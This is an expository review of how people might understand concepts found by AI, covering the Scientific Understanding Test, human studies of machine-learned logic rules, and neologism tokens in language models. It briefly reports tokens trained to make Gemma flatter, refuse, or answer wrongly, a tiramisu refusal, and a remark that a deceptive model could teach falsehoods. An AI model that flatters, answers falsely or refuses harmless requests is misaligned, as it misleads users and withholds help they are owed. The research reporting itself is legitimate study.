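*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer search for new quantum experiments that found one with far more entanglement than expected. Entangled particles share a joint state that nobody can describe particle by particle. The physicists worked out the principle behind the machine's solution and can now apply it without a computer.

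A simplified version of the principle uses four light detectors, A, B, C and D. Each crystal is named after two detectors and occasionally sends one photon to each of them. Crystals AB and CD emit red photons, and crystals AC and BD emit blue ones. The physicists keep only the runs in which every detector catches exactly one photon. In those runs, either AB and CD fired, which gives four red photons, or AC and BD fired, which gives four blue ones. If nothing in the setup could reveal which pair of crystals fired, the photons are in a combination of both states, so they are entangled. The rule is that the colors are entangled only if at least two different sets of crystals could each give every detector exactly one photon.

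| What Hills expects | What it means for the crystals |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow the argument above |
| Explain in one's own words | Tell a colleague why it matters that nothing reveals which crystals fired |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Hear that two sets could have fired, and conclude that the photons are entangled |
| Draw the conclusion in an altered case | Hear that BD is gone, and conclude that the entanglement is gone too, because only AB and CD can now supply all four detectors |
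| Give the reason for the conclusion | Hear that the photons are entangled, and name the two sets |
| Give the reason in an altered case | Hear that adding a crystal AD made no difference, and explain that AD is useless without BC |

The altered cases matter most because they can expose a wrong rule. A student who has picked up the rule "more crystals, more entanglement" would correctly rank the setups with two crystals (AB and CD), four crystals and all six, which have one, two and three sets. The mistake appears only with three crystals, which do no better than two, or with five, which do no better than four, so a teacher who tested only even numbers of crystals would miss it.

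### Whether telling is enough

If understanding is an ability, one person may not be able to give it to another by talking. Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2008 that people can acquire knowledge, but not understanding, by taking someone's word for it. Myles Burnyeat had earlier made this case with the example of a schoolchild who learns from a teacher that certain statements prove a theorem. The child may know that they do without seeing how they fit together, and Burnyeat called seeing this "something one can only do for oneself". Hills adds that abilities usually take practice, since hardly anyone learns to swim from a textbook.

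Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, compares passing on knowledge and passing on understanding to two ways of giving someone a corkscrew. On the view of Zagzebski and Burnyeat, knowledge is like a corkscrew handed over whole, while understanding is like a box of parts that the recipient must assemble. If the recipient has to do that much, it is doubtful that understanding has been transmitted.

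Grimm thinks knowledge seems easier to pass on than understanding only because the examples are badly chosen. While Grimm was waiting at Paddington Station for a train to King's Cross, an announcement said that a passenger's illness had delayed the train and that a bus was waiting upstairs. Everyone on the platform now understood why there was no train, and they all went up to the bus. They did not understand much, but they could rule out a strike or an equipment fault. Knowledge can also be hard to pass on. Someone who knows no linguistics learns next to nothing from hearing that phonemes can take variant allophones. Grimm concludes that telling works when the listener is "primed", meaning they already have the right concepts and abilities, and usually fails otherwise.

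Grimm and Burnyeat differ mostly over whether to say that understanding has been transmitted when the listener has done part of the work. Grimm accepts that no amount of coaxing can guarantee that another person will see a connection, and Burnyeat never denied that explanations help.

Grimm's condition is the more useful part of the dispute for machine-invented concepts. The passengers already knew about trains and illness, so one new fact was enough. Similarly, a pathologist can do a lot with the sentence "tumor cells close to fat cells go with worse survival", whereas the hospital administrator could only repeat it. An experiment on whether people can learn such concepts from a description therefore shows little unless it also reports what they already knew.

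Grimm's examples also involve a speaker who already understands, such as the station staff who knew why the train was late. Nobody yet knows why TAF predicts survival, so there is no explanation to pass on, whole or in parts.

### A test with a student, a teacher and a referee

Krenn and colleagues adopt an account of scientific understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. According to them, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible to them if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, without air resistance, a dropped object falls a distance of ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone who finds this intelligible can see at once that an object falling for twice as long falls four times as far.

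Krenn and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did not by itself provide understanding under this standard. A program that found the best possible battery material would also fall short if chemists couldn't use the underlying principle elsewhere. Krenn and colleagues distinguish three roles for a computer: a microscope that shows people what they could not otherwise observe, a source of surprises that people then explain, and an agent that understands something itself. The quantum experiment belongs to the second role, and in 2022 they knew of no example of the third.

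To recognize an agent of the third kind, they proposed the Scientific Understanding Test:

1. A teacher, who may be a human or a machine, explains a theory and its characteristic consequences to a human student.
2. A human referee questions the teacher and the student separately, in various contexts.
3. If the referee can't tell their explanations apart in quality, and the explanations are not trivial, the teacher has scientific understanding.

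The test is meant to judge the teacher, but it is more useful for judging the student. Burnyeat's point explains why their understanding can differ. A student who does most of the assembly may end up with better explanations than the teacher gave. The referee could then tell them apart, and the test would come out negative even though the student had understood something new. Physicists learned from the program that found the quantum experiment, although it explained nothing. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) treats it as an open question whether an AI system must understand something to help people understand it.

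A positive result can also mislead. Krenn and colleagues set aside whether the explanations are true, so a teacher and a student who both wrongly believed that more crystals mean more entanglement could pass if the referee asked only about two, four and six crystals. Choosing better questions is hard when the concept is new, because no human referee has mastered it. One remedy is to have the student predict the results of experiments that nobody has run, and then run them.

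Krenn and colleagues also believe that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to pass it on, even if it is far beyond what experts know. They give no argument for this, and it conflicts with Grimm's point about priming. When a student fails, the test doesn't show whether the teacher doesn't understand, the teacher explains badly, or the student lacks something the explanation requires.

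### How the accounts judge the same learner

Grimm has since worked with the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and others on a scheme for comparing accounts of understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) uses the scheme mainly to clarify what people mean when they claim that a machine understands, but also applies it to people trying to understand machines. On ability-based accounts, such as Hills's, understanding consists in what someone can do. On model-based accounts, it consists in something internal, for instance a mental model with the same structure as the thing understood, and good performance is only evidence of that.

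Two programs that predict how far an object will fall illustrate the difference. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances, and EQUATION calculates ½gt², ignoring air resistance. On one imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%. A scientist who equates understanding with the test score will favor LOOK-UP. One who cares about how the programs work internally will favor EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time. An ability-based account can also favor EQUATION if it counts performance on new cases. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, whereas EQUATION gives 30.6 meters.

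Either kind of account can add a requirement about history or experience. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels a picture with the arbitrary signal "class 949". Someone can find out what the system has learned to recognize by looking up the training images for that class, which show strawberries. A requirement about experience might be that nobody fully understands strawberries without having tasted one.

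The table applies these accounts to one of the two pathologists who learned TAF from examples and graded the cases from Monza.

| Account | What to measure | The pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Uses the name as others do and accepts correction | Has the concept |
| Ability to recognize cases | Accuracy on new cases | Probably understands it, though the two pathologists sometimes gave different grades |
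| Hills's abilities | Reasons, and conclusions in altered cases | Does not understand why TAF predicts survival |
| De Regt and Dieks | Rough predictions from a theory, without calculation | Has no theory to predict from |
| Model-based | Errors on cases chosen to separate rival ideas of the concept | Unknown until someone runs such a test |
| Required history | Contact with real examples | Meets the requirement |
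| Required experience | What the person reports experiencing | Unclear which experience would count |

Some of these verdicts are compatible because they concern different things. Chen and colleagues recommend stating exactly what someone is supposed to understand. The pathologist may understand which tissue counts as TAF without understanding why it is associated with early death, or why the survival model gave it high scores.

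Accounts of understanding can still disagree when the target is the same. Suppose the pathologist has actually learned "tumor touching fat" and so rejects patches in which the tumor lies close to fat without touching it, though the machine's category includes them. Measured against that category, the pathologist has learned the wrong concept. But if those patches don't help predict survival, as Reitsam and colleagues' results suggest, the pathologist might predict patients' survival as well as someone who had copied the machine's category exactly, or better. The pathologist would then understand the concept under an ability-based account that tests predictions, but not under a model-based account that requires a match with the machine's category.

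## Experiments with rules and relations invented by learning programs

Nobody can write down exactly what the tumor adipose feature is, so it is hard to tell whether a pathologist has learned it correctly. Some learning programs express what they learn as explicit rules, which avoids this problem. An experimenter can show people the rules, with or without helpful names, and then mark their answers right or wrong.

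Most of these experiments use inductive logic programming. The user supplies background facts, plus examples and counterexamples of a property or relation, and the program searches for rules that cover the examples and exclude the counterexamples. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) illustrates this with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The background facts are that Alice and Bob are Lego builders and that Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. The program learns that people are happy if they are Lego builders and enjoy Lego.

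### A relation without a name

Suppose a program has facts about who is whose mother and father, and must learn what a grandparent is. Using only those two relations, it needs four rules, one each for a father's father, a father's mother, a mother's father and a mother's mother. It can shorten this by adding a relation of its own:

```
grandparent(X,Y) if inv(X,Z) and inv(Z,Y)
inv(X,Y) if mother(X,Y)
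inv(X,Y) if father(X,Y)
```

The first line defines X as a grandparent of Y if X has the relation "inv" to some person Z and Z has it to Y. The other two lines define "inv" as being someone's mother or father. People recognize this as "parent", a word the program was never given. Researchers call creating a new relation like this predicate invention ("predicate" is the logician's term for a property or relation). The name "inv" is arbitrary, but its definition is complete.

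An invented relation has to save more than it adds, as in Cao and Yang's condition about cost. If every relation name and variable counts as one symbol, "parent" shortens the definition of grandparent from 36 symbols to 21 and that of great-grandparent from 96 to 24, including the symbols needed to define "parent" itself. It lengthens the definition of grandfather from 18 symbols to 21, because that definition uses "parent" only once.

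Whether such rules help people is a separate question, and the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie made it part of the definition of success. In 1988 Michie proposed three grades of machine learning:

- **Weak:** the program uses sample data to do better on later data.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than they would by studying the same examples alone.

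Inductive logic programs reach the strong grade automatically because they output readable rules. Establishing the ultra-strong grade requires an experiment with people, and hardly anyone ran one for almost thirty years.

### Family trees with the names removed

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues defined the comprehensibility of a set of rules as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. In April 2016 they tested cognitive science students at Osnabrück who had all taken at least one course in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. After exclusions, 78 students remained.

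Each student worked through rules for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor, in that order. The rules always called the relation they defined "p". Some students read rules containing the words "mother" and "father", while others read "q1" and "q2" instead and saw a tree without family names. For two of the four problems, each student's rules also included the invented "parent" relation, called "p1". Some students had to suggest a meaningful name for p before answering questions about it, and others did so afterward.

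Each problem had seven questions. Five asked whether p held between two particular people, and two asked who could fill a blank. Someone who guessed every answer would average 3 correct out of 7.

Students who saw familiar names did better on average on all four problems, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where the estimated gain was 1.55 questions. Even this result is doubtful, because the two versions of the grandfather problem, as printed in the paper, define different relations. The rules without p1 describe a father of someone's father or mother, which is a grandfather. The rules with p1 describe a parent of someone's father, which includes the father's mother and leaves out the mother's father. If the students saw the rules in this form, some of them were answering questions about a different relation.

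The benefit of familiar names also seems to depend on expertise. In a pilot study at Imperial College London, 13 of 16 computer science students with a strong background in logic answered everything correctly, and the names made no difference to them.

Only the building blocks were given familiar names. The target was always called "p", so the experiment could not show whether calling it "grandparent" would have helped. The invented relation brought no general benefit. It may have helped with great-grandparent, where it shortens the rules most, but only among students who saw meaningless names and had not yet tried to name "p", and that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

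Many students could work out what p was:

| Relation | Students who named p correctly (of 78) | Their average score | Average score of those who gave a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

On the first three problems, students who got the name wrong still answered at least five of the seven questions correctly on average. They could apply the rules without recognizing the relation, perhaps by working through them line by line, since the rules appeared again beside the first question. But for ancestor, whose definition refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor), students who gave a wrong name did about as well as someone guessing.

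Their wrong names tended to be too narrow for grandparent, such as "grandfather" or "grandson", and too broad for ancestor, such as "related".

Students who found the right name may have scored higher because the name helped them, or they may have found it because they already understood the rules. The second explanation seems more likely, because asking students to name p before the questions did not generally improve their scores.

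Schmid and colleagues also asked students to name p1, the relation that stands for what a program would invent, but the paper gives success rates only for p. The students had known all the relations in the experiment since childhood, so recognizing them meant matching a definition to an existing word. The researchers left relations that are new to people for later work. Such relations may be hard to find. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) still considers it unresolved how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

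### Rules that people could not find for themselves

In December 2016 the same five researchers returned to Osnabrück to test for ultra-strong learning. They disguised the grandparent relation as an invented chemical relation called "exothermic". The word's ordinary meaning, giving off heat, was no clue to the answer.

One group of 22 students first studied examples and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote something down, and only one got it right. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new cases. After reading the rules that the program Metagol had learned, they averaged 5.24 on a second, equivalent test. Practice on the first test can't account for much of this gain, because another 21 students who read the rules straight away averaged 4.33, and the difference between 4.33 and 5.24 was not significant.

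The gain is large, though the low starting score exaggerates it a little. Guessing would have produced about 3, so many students must have chosen "don't know" before they saw the rules. As far as its materials show, the experiment didn't involve predicate invention. Students read four rules, the number that grandparent requires when the program has not invented "parent". The experiment showed that people can apply a rule that they could not have found from the examples. They may have done so without realizing that the strange chemistry represented a family tree.

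### When a machine's rule makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, described the chemistry result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, and then asked whether a machine's explanation could also do harm. The researchers, some of whom had worked on the earlier experiments, used tic-tac-toe. They gave a learning program the idea of a "pair", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The program learned a rule for each distance from victory:

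- **One move away:** complete a line.
- **Two moves away:** make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair and has no immediate win.
- **Three moves away:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it you can reach the two-pair position.

Three trials with ordinary tic-tac-toe found no consistent effect. Most adults already played well, and the German middle-school pupils seemed overwhelmed by the information. The researchers therefore disguised tic-tac-toe as the Island Game, which has the same structure, though few people would notice. Players win by taking all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource.

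Ninety people recruited online learned what a pair was, took a test of 15 positions and then studied nine more, learning which of two moves was correct. One group also saw the program's rule for each position, which the researchers had translated into words and pictures. The final test used rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15 positions. The main analysis covered the 58 people with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

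The explanations improved play in positions two moves from a win (p = 0.028). They made no difference one move from a win, and made play significantly worse three moves from a win (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and easier to apply than working out the answer directly. The three-move rule is too long to learn, and "complete a line" is no easier than working out the answer, since anyone looking for a winning move is already doing that.

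They measure how hard a rule is to learn by the number of programs of the same size that a learner might have to consider. If a program has n rules, each built from one of m templates with at most j conditions, and there are p basic relations, the number is

mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so there are 32ⁿ possible programs with n rules. That is 1,024 programs with two rules, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. The three-move strategy has seven rules when the program's shorthand is written out in full.

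The researchers estimated people's limit from participants' written descriptions of their strategies. The online participants could describe about two rules' worth, and a small group of students at Bamberg about four. No one in either group described the three-move strategy well. Because these limits come from the same experiment, the formula explains the result after the fact and did not predict where explanations would start to do harm.

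The researchers think people did worse because they remembered only part of the rule. This is plausible, because a player who remembers only "make one pair" will choose moves that make a pair and lead nowhere, whereas a player with no rule might have looked ahead. This is one way that using a strategy by rote, even one that sounds right, can be worse than having no rule.

### Learning the parts first

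People may find a long rule manageable if they already know some of its parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with sorting. Their program needed five rules to define a sorting method from scratch, but only three once it had learned to merge two sorted lists.

Participants sorted pictures of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two fruits at a time. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. With each teaching order, some participants also saw explanations of merging based on the program's rules. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analyzed 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average, about 20 in each of the four groups. They mainly measured how closely each participant's final order of fruit matched the correct one.

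People who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). This may be partly because they had practiced sorting more recently, since everyone took the sorting test last. The explanations had no significant effect on either merging or sorting.

The researchers also compared the pairs of fruit people weighed to the steps of 24 sorting algorithms. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, use of merge sort rose from 2 of 80 attempts in training to 16 of 160 in the test. This was some evidence that beginners had rediscovered an efficient method without being shown it. Among those who also saw the explanations, merge sort rose only from no attempts in training to 4 of 160 in the test, and they turned more often to quick sort, another efficient method. Even if the explanations conveyed the idea of merging, few people used it when sorting.

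### Examples chosen by a machine

A machine can also teach a concept by choosing good examples, without giving a rule or a name. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained one neural network, the teacher, to choose examples for another, the student. When the two networks trained together, they tended to develop a private code, in which a picture of a giraffe could stand for "dog". The researchers prevented this by first training the student on random examples and then training the teacher to suit it. The teacher then chose examples that made sense to people. To teach "red", for instance, it showed a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one, which had only color in common.

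The researchers tested 80 people on concepts of this sort, defined by one or two of the properties size, color, shape and border. Each person saw two examples of a concept and then classified four new images, two of which belonged. Those who saw the teacher's examples got 76% right, compared with 71% for those who saw random ones and 50% expected from guessing. People tended to give too much weight to color.

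A second experiment, with 60 people, was much harder. Each concept consisted of lines of roughly one of two lengths, such as 8 or 16, just as "lamp" covers both desk lamps and floor lamps. After seeing two example lines, people rated how likely each of five test lines, of lengths 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, was to belong. To get a concept right, they had to give high ratings to both correct lengths and low ratings to the other three. People who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the concepts right, and people who saw random examples got 8% right. The best individual scores in the two groups were 70% and 20%, respectively.

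The teacher had shown people the right two lengths, but most still failed. Milli and colleagues think many of them assumed the concept had a single typical length, and so thought a line of 12 was an excellent example after seeing lines of 8 and 16. Nobody had told the participants that every concept had two peaks, which the student network had learned in training.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. In four of the ten concepts, the two lengths were neighbors, such as 8 and 12, with no test line between them. Someone who wrongly accepted every line from one example to the other, and no others, would still have scored 40% by getting those four right. People must have made other mistakes too, perhaps by accepting lines just outside the range. They could not tell from two well-chosen examples what kind of concept to look for, though a single sentence could have explained it.

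### Names written by language models

Language models can suggest names for invented relations. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave seven models sets of logical rules in which some relations had only placeholder names. Each model suggested three names for each relation and then chose one of them as the best. Four models judged the names, giving 1 point to a name that was correct and precise, half a point to one that was correct but too general, and 0 to any other. Fourteen people scored most of the names on the same scale.

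All but one of the models recognized "parent" in the rule for grandparent. They had more trouble with a rule that finds the least common multiple of two numbers by multiplying them and dividing by their greatest common divisor. For 4 and 6, this gives 24 ÷ 2 = 12. The human judges preferred the correct name for the multiplication step, but the model judges' favorite was "findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate". That name describes what the step is for in this one rule, so a reader who met the relation in another rule would not know that it meant multiplying.

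Most models gave a relation meaning "is a divisor of" a name meaning the reverse, "is divisible by". The human judges noticed this mistake, unlike the model judges. But four of the 14 human judges gave full marks, and another four gave half marks, to "ancestor" as the name for a family relation, which Gentili and colleagues count as wrong.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current models would do. The choice of relations is a more lasting limitation. The researchers wrote most of the rules themselves and then removed the names, so a familiar correct name already existed. Only one relation came from a program that had invented it. It covered any two places joined by a road or a one-way street, and several models sensibly called it something like "directly connected". For 24 relations from a chemistry dataset, the researchers could not judge the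 suggested names without an expert.

The human judges rated the names but didn't have to apply the rules to new cases, so we can't tell from the study whether "directly connected" helps a reader more than "inv1" does. Researchers could test this with Schmid and colleagues' seven questions by giving one group rules containing "p1" and another group the same rules with a name generated by a model instead.

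## New words for concepts inside language models

Any concepts a language model has formed lie among billions of numbers, so the model can't print them as rules the way a logic-learning program can. Researchers who want to talk about one of these concepts usually call it by the nearest English word. Hewitt and colleagues argue in a position paper that this is a mistake, and that people and models need new words, or neologisms, for each other's concepts.

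### The case for new vocabulary

A familiar word, such as "sentiment" in "sentiment neuron", can mislead people into thinking they already know what the model's concept is. A long description avoids this, but people have to repeat it every time they mention the concept. Dutch speakers can say *gezelligheid* where English speakers need a phrase about warmth, coziness and friendship. People can also combine a short word with others to make new ones, such as "houseboat" and "courthouse".

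Hewitt and colleagues want new words that are specific enough to be informative but general enough to be used often. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever come up, and "thing" conveys almost nothing even though people use it constantly. They also want the concepts to be within people's reach, a condition they borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who was interested in what learners can do with help but not yet alone.

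Hewitt and colleagues disagree with people who expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close by itself. Those people point out that models have come to share more human concepts as they have grown, but Hewitt and colleagues reply that this was true only while models were catching up. A system that plays Go better than any person can, by definition, do something people don't yet know how to do. Researchers who hope to reverse-engineer models completely object instead that a full map of a model's circuits would make new words unnecessary. The reply is that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm.

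A harder objection is that English is already good enough. People explain new ideas by combining old ones, and it is doubtful that anyone can understand something they can't describe. Hewitt and colleagues mostly concede this. They accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, and say only that the description could be long and cumbersome. That is a much weaker claim than their title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. It also leaves open how a person would learn the new word, if not from a description or examples. They acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

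### Teaching a model a new word

It is easier to teach a new word to a model than to a person. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did it in four steps:

1. **Add a token.** A model stores each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new token and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
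2. **Freeze everything else.** No other number in the model can change.
3. **Collect examples.** They take an ordinary question, such as how to get promoted, and add a request for a "~c answer", where ~c is the new token. They pair it with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected one that doesn't, usually the model's normal answer.
4. **Train the embedding.** They adjust the new token's numbers until prompts that contain it make the chosen responses more likely.

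Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the token is absent. Training also changes few numbers. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on the model Mistral 7B. Each new word consisted of 4,096 numbers, while the light form of fine-tuning they compared it with changed 3.4 million.

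Training minimizes a loss with two terms. Let g_c be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response, and g_r the same for the rejected response. Then

loss = −log σ(β(g_c − g_r)) − log σ(βg_c)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) and β is a constant, which Park and colleagues set to 0.2. The first term falls as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one. The second falls only if the chosen response itself becomes more likely. At the start both gains are zero and the loss is 1.39. If g_c rises to 10 and g_r falls to −10, the loss drops to 0.15. A token that merely made the rejected response less likely (g_c = 0, g_r = −20) would open up the same lead, but its loss would still be 0.71.

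Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and seven simple concepts such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. A stronger model wrote the examples, 2,100 for each concept, and 100 other questions served as the test. They scored each token by how much of the distance it covered between the model's usual behavior and the training examples:

score = (result − usual behavior) / (training examples − usual behavior)

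For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. The token closed 98% of that gap, bringing the average answer down to about two sentences. Across the seven concepts, tokens closed an average of 92% of the gap. Tokens also worked for five concepts that were more complicated, such as bringing islands into every answer.

People already had all of these concepts, and a new word may not be necessary for such concepts. Park and colleagues trained one token for answers under 50 words and another for answers suited to schoolchildren. The first token scored 95.5%, compared with 94.8% for the English instruction that had produced its training examples. The second scored 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for its English instruction.

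Two of the experiments came closer to a machine's own concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained a token for answers to which Gemini, a larger model, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. No English word means this. With the token, 67% of Gemma's answers met this criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

In the other experiment, described in their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a token on the highest-scoring ones, so that the token stood for what Gemma rates as good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma gave an effusive answer. When asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. On average, Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. A person can learn that Gemma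 gives higher scores to rich language and lower scores to refusals, but only by reading the answers that the token helps to produce.

### Asking the model what the word means

Asking the model would be faster. Hewitt and colleagues found that Gemma could often describe a new token in English, although its training had included no descriptions. They call this self-verbalization. In the simplest version, they asked for a list of synonyms and wrote the first words of Gemma's reply themselves so that it would comply. In the longer version, they asked it twelve questions, such as what answers of this kind are like, and then had Gemini condense the replies into a single instruction.

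Such a description could easily be made up, so the researchers checked it with a method called plug-in evaluation. They replaced the token in the prompt with the description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. The last three columns of the table give scores on the scale above.

| Concept | Usual answers | Training examples | New token | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
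| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | 24% |

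The long descriptions did nearly as well as the tokens, averaging 83%, but single synonyms did much worse. For the short-answer token, which had started from the embedding of "accurate", Gemma produced "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". For the token that made it say "like" all the time, which had started from the embedding of "single", it produced "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These seem to be synonyms of the starting words, which training had not fully erased, so a reader would learn very little from them about what the tokens do.

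A high score doesn't guarantee a good description either. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, which works out to 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, well above the examples. Its instructions were to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with one random word or a string of characters. This produces wrong answers, but a person who read the description would expect gibberish and might not recognize a fluent answer that was false.

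Park and colleagues let their model use the new token in its own replies, which Hewitt and colleagues had prevented. When they asked what the token for child-friendly answers meant, the model occasionally made up words, including "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". It explained "poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand, though a reader who saw only the word would probably think of poverty. Park and colleagues suspect that the made-up words were failed attempts to produce the token itself, since the model had never seen it in a response.

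### The word "lack"

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from a result that the researchers first saw as a failure. They had trained a token on one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms, and its list included "absence", "no" and "lack". Hewitt recounts in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that they had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and thought "lack" was plainly wrong.

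They asked Gemma ordinary questions and added "Give me a lack answer." The average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma gave little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the token, from 37 sentences to 4.

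Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people would think is unrelated to the token but that has the same effect on a model. They checked whether the model might be picking up part of a word such as "laconic", and found no synonym of "short" that shares a piece with "lack". Not every word in that position shortens the answers, since "record", which Gemma offered for a one-sentence token in the later experiments, had no effect.

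"Lack" may describe the token better than the researchers' name does. According to Hewitt, when someone asks Gemma in plain English for a single-sentence answer, the reply doesn't have the clipped tone of replies produced with the token. The token apparently learned both the tone and the length from the examples.

Nobody asked people what a "lack answer" might be, though, so the "machine-only" part rests on the researchers' own reaction. Some readers might guess that it means an answer with something left out, which is roughly right.

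### Effects on models and on readers

Gemma's first synonym for the long-answer token was "detailed". That word would give a person roughly the right idea, but it did not make Gemma's answers any longer. Plug-in evaluation would therefore reject "detailed", even though it helps a reader, and accept "lack", which probably doesn't.

This is not a flaw if the aim is to control a model, but it matters when researchers offer the description as a way for people to understand the model. To test that, they would have to give a person the description, show them pairs of new answers and ask which answer in each pair the token had produced. The pairs would need to separate similar interpretations, for example by setting a long answer in a clipped tone against a single sentence in a chatty one. Someone who took the description to mean "one sentence" would then choose differently from someone who took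 it to mean "terse".

Hewitt also warns that nobody knows when self-verbalization works. The concepts so far mostly show up in the wording of an answer, and those that don't may be harder for a model to describe.

### Teaching by dialogue

Kim and colleagues propose that models should teach their concepts to people interactively. The model would keep track of what the learner knows, volunteer examples, set quizzes and change its approach when the learner goes wrong. Unlike a description, which is the same for every reader, this kind of teaching can reveal what a particular learner has misunderstood.

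They also explain how to test whether the teaching has worked. Suppose the concept is "superhuman chess concept 23". After the lessons, the learner predicts whether the concept applies to each of a set of new positions, and the researchers compare these predictions with the machine's classifications. Unlike plug-in evaluation, this transfer test measures the person. If the machine's classifications aren't available, the researchers would have to use results instead, such as whether the player's rating goes up.

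Kim and colleagues expect several difficulties. A model may be unable to explain its own behavior, just as native speakers usually can't state the grammar they follow. Every conversation takes a different course, so experiments are hard to repeat. A deceptive model could teach something false, so they prefer other methods where safety is at stake.

They suggest that language models could stand in for the learners while researchers develop the method, because trials with people are expensive. The "lack" result is a reason for caution, because a model acting as the student might do well after a lesson that would mean nothing to a person, and the researchers would not notice until they tried the lesson on someone.

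The proposal's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no trial with people. The experiments with human data are simpler. People receive a signal or a label and have to work out what it refers to without being able to ask about it.

### Decoding signals that agents invented

AI agents that have to cooperate can develop signals of their own. Researchers usually study this with a reference game, in which a sender sees a target image and sends a signal, and a receiver tries to pick out the target from other images. A person can take the receiver's place.

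In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) trained agents to talk about ten kinds of picture, six of animals and four of vehicles. Each signal was a point on a plane. The researchers labelled eight of the ten points in English and showed them to people, followed by a ninth point without a label. People then chose which of two pictures, one of an animal and one of a vehicle, the ninth point meant. They were right 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

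So people can interpret a signal they have never seen if it belongs to a system they partly know. Here they only had to notice whether the new point was closer to the animals or to the vehicles. The agents had a reason to arrange the points this way, because the researchers had built in the distinction by penalizing them less for confusing two animals than for confusing an animal with a vehicle. If the signals had been unrelated, like a list of code numbers, knowing the eight labels would not have helped people interpret a new one.

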